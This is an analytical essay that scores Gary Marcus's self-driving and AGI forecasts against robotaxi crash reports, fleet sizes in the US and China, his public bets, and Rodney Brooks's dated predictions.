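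This is remote driving, which Marcus doubted would work as a permanent solution. Motorhead found five crash reports in which a remote employee was driving a Tesla robotaxi when it crashed. In four, the car had stopped or could not go on by itself. None of the more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and its competitor Zoox have filed since 2021 describes anything similar. The crashes support Marcus's doubts about remote driving, but not necessarily his reason, since a remote driver can crash through ordinary human error as well as through a slow data link. They also don't show that Tesla's cars fall short of Level 4, because a car that stops safely and waits for a person to move it can still meet that definition.

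Marcus's forecast has held for three years and has three to go, but it is more likely to fail now than it was in 2023. Tesla already runs driverless taxis in the cities where it plans to sell Cybercabs, so it could prove Marcus wrong without reaching Level 5. It would have to finish the recovery software, satisfy the regulators and drop its own ban on commercial use. Musk often misses his dates, which makes the forecast more likely to hold. But even if Tesla introduced unsupervised driving in customers' cars two years late, it would still have six months to let some of those cars carry passengers.

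### What the crash reports show

Early figures were very weak evidence of how safe Tesla's robotaxis were. In early 2026 the news site Electrek calculated that the robotaxis had crashed about once every 57,000 miles. Tesla had not published the mileage for the whole period, so Electrek extrapolated it from an earlier trend. Tesla had also redacted most of its crash reports, so readers could not tell a serious collision from a scrape or judge who was at fault. The cars had a safety monitor aboard for nearly all those miles, so the figure is of little use in judging how they drive without one.

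By November, Motorhead had more data. Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes to NHTSA since July 2025, 24 of them in cars with no monitor. Those 24 crashes occurred over nearly 2 million driverless miles, or about one per 80,000 miles. Motorhead concludes that crashes have been rising faster than mileage, but the published numbers for the driverless cars suggest the opposite. They had nine crashes from May to July, when their total mileage was a little over 380,000, or about one per 40,000 to 50,000 miles. In August and September they had 15 more over roughly 1.6 million miles, or about one per 100,000. These crash counts are small, but they don't show a decline in safety.

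They also don't show that the cars are less safe than human drivers, which is the claim in the post's title. The federal reports include the kind of minor bumps that Teoh and colleagues left out when they compared Waymo with human drivers. The Turkish site Webtekno reported in *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* that the Cybercab was in eight crashes in its first two months, and that the four in driverless service all happened at about 8 km/h or less.

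Injuries are a better comparison, but the sources conflict. Tesla's safety report lists no injuries between 22 January and 18 October 2026, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the shareholder meeting. In the federal reports, Motorhead found one driverless crash that sent someone to hospital. The two counts may cover different trips. Webtekno says the Cybercab's two injury crashes happened in high-speed trials with a test driver, which Tesla might leave out of a report on its taxi service.

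Injuries have been rare by either count. Over 2 million miles, there would be about seven or eight injury crashes at the human rate Waymo uses for its own cities, and one or two at Waymo's rate. Tesla's zero or one is closer to Waymo's record than to human drivers'. But Tesla drives in different places, and a couple of unreported or reclassified crashes would change that comparison. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is based on more than a hundred times as many miles.

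### Marcus's bets

Marcus has also tried to get people to bet on their forecasts. His best-known offer to Musk was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as powerful and flexible as human intelligence, and had no clause about cars. In late May 2022 Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the sum, and others raised the pool to $500,000.

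Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, listed five tests, which Marcus had drawn up with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. To count as AGI, an AI would have to pass at least three:

- follow a film and explain its characters and their motives
- do the same for novels
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
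- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Musk had not replied when their article appeared on 3 June. None of the five tests involved driving, but in the article they wrote that Musk's promised self-driving taxis "still aren't here". They also gave driving, especially in unexpected circumstances, as an example of an everyday task at which AI still failed.

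In a later bet, Marcus and the forecaster Nathan Young wagered on the progress of Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis. On 25 June 2025, within days of Tesla's launch in Austin, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on who would win. The question closes on 31 December 2026, and Metaculus expects to settle it by 1 March 2027. The terms of the bet and the side each man took are unclear. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) showed Marcus with a 66 percent chance and Young with 27 percent, but only eight people had made forecasts. Waymo's large national lead doesn't show who will win, because the bet could depend on whether Tesla reaches a threshold rather than on which company is ahead.

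## The forecasts for 2025 and 2029, and the lesson drawn for other AI

Marcus began 2025 with a list of 25 predictions for the year, sorted by how confident he was. One of the 17 under "high confidence" was that "truly driverless cars, in which no human is required to attend to traffic", would operate only in "a modest number of cities, mainly in the West, mainly in good weather". He added that people who drive for a living would remain a large part of the economy.

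The part about human drivers was clearly right, since Lyft alone was giving about 19 million rides a week that autumn, nearly all with a person driving. The part about the number of cities was also right. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* counted five major American cities with Waymo service in 2025 and two with smaller services from Zoox, or six in total because San Francisco was on both lists. China had driverless services too, but *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reported that Baidu's Apollo Go had reached only 30 cities even in October 2026, and that figure appears to include cities where it was still testing. A few dozen of the world's thousands of cities is surely a "modest" number, though the word has no fixed meaning.

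Marcus was right about the weather if good weather means little snow, because none of Waymo's five cities (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta) had hard winters. He was less accurate if rain also counts as bad weather, because Guangzhou and Shenzhen, two of the main Chinese markets, have long wet summers.

### Whether the cars were mainly in the West

"The West" could mean western countries or the American West. If Marcus meant the American West, his forecast describes Waymo well, since three of its five cities are there, but it leaves out China. Western countries are the more natural reading in a forecast about driverless cars in general, and if he meant those, he may well have been wrong.

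Apollo Go's cars had driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres by 31 October 2026, according to 杨, including about 34 million in the third quarter. If they kept up that pace all year, they had driven about 280 million kilometres (170 million miles) before 2026. Waymo's driverless total was 127 million miles in September 2025 and more than 220 million in March 2026, so the two companies' totals were probably close at the start of 2026. This comparison may overstate Apollo Go's driverless distance, because its total could include driving with a safety monitor aboard. But other Chinese companies were also running robotaxis, so "mainly in the West" was at best debatable.

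The Chinese fleets were large by autumn 2026. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a stock-exchange filing, reports 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. The company's cars in Guangzhou cover a connected area of more than 1,000 square kilometres, nearly nine times the size of San Francisco. Its competitor WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis a month later, about 600 of them in the Middle East, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Together that is over 5,000 cars, not counting Apollo Go's. Waymo had 3,000 in February, and Tesla had about 1,300 in December.

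Fleet size can exaggerate how much people use a service, though, and it appears to in WeRide's case. The company reported robotaxi revenue of a little over 100 million yuan for the quarter, more than 90 percent of it from abroad, which leaves roughly 10 million yuan for China. It also reported that each car in China completed 21 rides a day. If all of its roughly 1,700 robotaxis outside the Middle East had worked at that rate, they would have given about 3.3 million rides, for about 3 yuan each, or less than 50 US cents. Either most of those cars were not carrying passengers, or WeRide books only a small part of the fare.

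Waymo was still well ahead of Apollo Go by distance in 2026. It drove about 50 million miles from April to June, while Apollo Go drove about 21 million from July to September. So the answer for 2026 depends on whether one counts cars or miles. Nobody has published comparable mileage for all the Chinese companies.

The services have also spread to places that Marcus's forecast did not suggest. *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that WeRide offers robotaxi rides in Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Singapore and the canton of Zurich. Apollo Go runs a commercial service in Dubai with only passengers aboard. In September Pony AI began driverless trial rides for invited passengers in Zagreb, where cold winters and frequent snow will test the weather clause better than winters in Phoenix.

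Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct and did not name the one that failed. It could be the car forecast, because of its wording about the West, but he may well have counted that one as a success. His list for 2026 had no forecast about driverless cars.

A count like that also gives easy and hard forecasts equal weight. The other sixteen included forecasts that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue and that AI models would go on making things up. In March 2026 Dave Goldblatt had AI models score 2,218 claims from Marcus's Substack newsletter, so Marcus was not marking his own claims. But a model still has to interpret "modest" or "mainly" before it can mark a claim right or wrong, and a high total would be weak evidence of Marcus's accuracy on cars if most of the claims were about chatbots.

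### A forecast for 2029 that can hardly fail

*Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, lists nine forecasts for 2029 attributed to Marcus. The one about cars is that driverless taxi rides will be common by then but available in fewer than half of the world's cities of over 100,000 people. The wording is second-hand and may not be exactly his.

The world has more than 4,000 cities of that size, so driverless taxis would have to reach over 2,000 of them to prove the forecast wrong. If 50 cities had them at the end of 2026 (a rough guess) and the number tripled every year, it would reach 1,350 by the end of 2029, and the forecast would still hold. The United States has only a few hundred cities that large, so a company could serve all of them without coming near the threshold.

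Getting this part right will be no evidence that Marcus can foresee how the industry develops, because a pessimist who expects 60 cities and an optimist who expects 1,000 would both agree with it. Traders on Manifold gave the forecast only a 52 percent chance, but the market is tiny, and some of them may have doubted that the rides will be common.

The first half is more interesting because in 2023 Marcus expected people to look back on the whole industry as an epic failure within a few years. If the copy is accurate, he now expects driverless cars to be common in many cities by 2029. He could be wrong, although "common" is vague enough that people could easily disagree about whether he was.

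### Whether Marcus moved his standard

In August 2023 Marcus refused to count a car as truly self-driving if a remote person could help it. Sixteen months later he predicted that truly driverless cars would "continue" to see limited use, which implies they were already on the road. Waymo still used remote assistants at that point. A critic can fairly object that Marcus applies a stricter standard when arguing that the industry has delivered nothing than when arguing that it is spreading slowly.

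Marcus has a decent defence. The test in his 2025 wording is whether a human is required to attend to traffic, and Waymo says its assistants don't do that. The looser standard also made his forecast riskier and helped the other side, which is the opposite of what moving the goalposts usually does. If remote help disqualified a car, about zero cities would have had driverless cars at the end of 2025, and he could not have lost.

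Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks, writing on 1 January 2025, as saying that the common understanding of self-driving cars had changed since 2018. Marcus also changed his standard, and he should have said so. The fair way to score him is to judge each forecast by the definition he gave with it, which was Level 5 for the November 2023 essay and something close to Level 4 for the 2025 list.

Brooks has dealt with the same problem more openly. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of forecasts with dates, many in the form "no earlier than", and he has graded them every year since. One was that driverless taxis would not be operating in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He had meant cars with no remote operators. In the summer of 2026 he announced that he would count services like Waymo's after all, though not those with a safety driver in the front, and he declared the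 forecast correct about 18 months early. Waymo had planned to go from five major cities to ten in 2026, and he did not expect it to go from ten to 50 in 2027.

This forecast is much more informative than Marcus's for 2029. A fast-growing industry might have reached half of the biggest cities in one rich country in ten years, and in 2018 many people in the industry expected that it would.

But Brooks is not consistent either. In the same table he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo already offers more or less that, so by the relaxed standard this forecast failed years ago. Brooks uses the label "hemming and hawing" for cases where something looks just like what he said would take much longer but is not what the industry had promised, and he still wants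 credit for accuracy. His example is Waymo, because staff can send its cars commands and gig workers come out to shut doors that passengers have left open. In effect, he relaxed the standard for a forecast that was safe anyway and kept it for one that he would otherwise have lost. Readers can see this inconsistency because he gave dates and definitions.

### Transformers and rare events

Marcus bases his claim that transformers will not get cars to Level 5 on how language models behave. He wrote that they "hallucinate a lot" and that high reliability and unusual cases are not their strong point.

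Both Waymo and Tesla have described using transformers for driving. This weakens Marcus's reasoning but does not refute his conclusion, since neither company has a Level 5 car. A language model that invents a court case and a network that predicts where a cyclist will go can share a basic design and still differ greatly in how often they fail, because engineers train them on different data and add different checks. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of Waymo's safety record is due to transformers and how much to its lidar, its maps and the people who advise its cars.

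His claim is also hard to test. If a Level 5 car that uses transformers appears in 2035, its makers will probably have combined them with other methods, and Marcus could credit those methods for its success. He has long argued for combining neural networks with older techniques for reasoning with explicit symbols.

Pony AI describes one way to overcome the shortage of rare events in driving data. The company first trains its software on human driving, which teaches the basic skills. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the software drives repeatedly through varied, complicated scenes in a simulator and adjusts its decisions based on the results. Pony AI argues that only this second stage can take the software beyond the limits of human driving data and enable it to handle rare dangers.

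If that works, a fleet does not have to drive a billion miles to encounter each kind of odd event, as the imaginary fleet in the example about Marcus's 2016 argument did. The company gives no figures for how much the second stage helps, though it reports that insuring one of its newest robotaxis now costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025. Simulation also does little to prepare cars for events that nobody thinks of, which were Marcus's main worry.

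### From cars to general AI

In November 2023, Marcus argued that if true self-driving is this hard, even after all the data that companies have collected and more than $100 billion of investment, then any dreams of AGI happening soon are "likely wildly unrealistic".

The argument depends on driving being easier than general intelligence. Most adults learn to drive, and driving is only one of the many things an AGI would have to do. In Marcus's view, the companies failed because they kept encountering events that nobody had anticipated, and he had written that August that more complicated domains tend to have more of these. The world as a whole is more complicated than its roads, so general AI should be further away than Level 5.

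Part of this is sound. If an AGI has to be able to do whatever a person can, including driving, then AGI cannot arrive before a machine that drives as widely as people do. But this doesn't tell us when either will arrive, or how good AI might become at everything else while cars remain at Level 4.

In 2026 AI systems proved famous conjectures, some of which had been open for decades or longer, and wrote out proofs that a computer could check step by step, but no car had reached Level 5. Marcus had expected progress in mathematics to be slow as well. One of the five tests he offered Musk in 2022 came from his forecast that in 2029 AI would still be unable to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. That forecast is still open, because proving a new theorem is a different task from translating any published proof. But on the Manifold page *In 2029 will any AI be able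 to take*, traders gave AI an 83 percent chance of passing the test, where passing means translating three-quarters of the mathematics proofs posted that year on a large preprint site.

The difference between mathematics and driving is largely in the consequences of a mistake. Complexity can't fully explain it, because mathematics is hardly simpler than city traffic. Suppose an AI finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a hundred. In 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 percent, and the checking program identifies the correct proof. The 990 or so failures use up some computing time. Now suppose a car handles 99.9 percent of junctions correctly and crosses 100 of them a day. On average, it gets one wrong every ten days, in traffic, where it can't try again.

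The inference from cars to AGI was therefore too broad, but a narrower version still holds. Where a mistake does serious harm and nobody can check the machine's answer in time, a system that is almost always right may still not be good enough, and the last rare failures can take many years to remove. Marcus made this narrower forecast too, writing in the same essay that language models in fields such as medicine might disappoint in a similar way, with years of promise while humans remained in the loop "for a very long time".

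That forecast has no date and begins with "may", so it is hard to score. Waymo's growth also suggests that needing human help is less of a disappointment than he assumed. A hospital might find great use for a system that handles routine cases and passes strange ones to a doctor, provided it can tell them apart.
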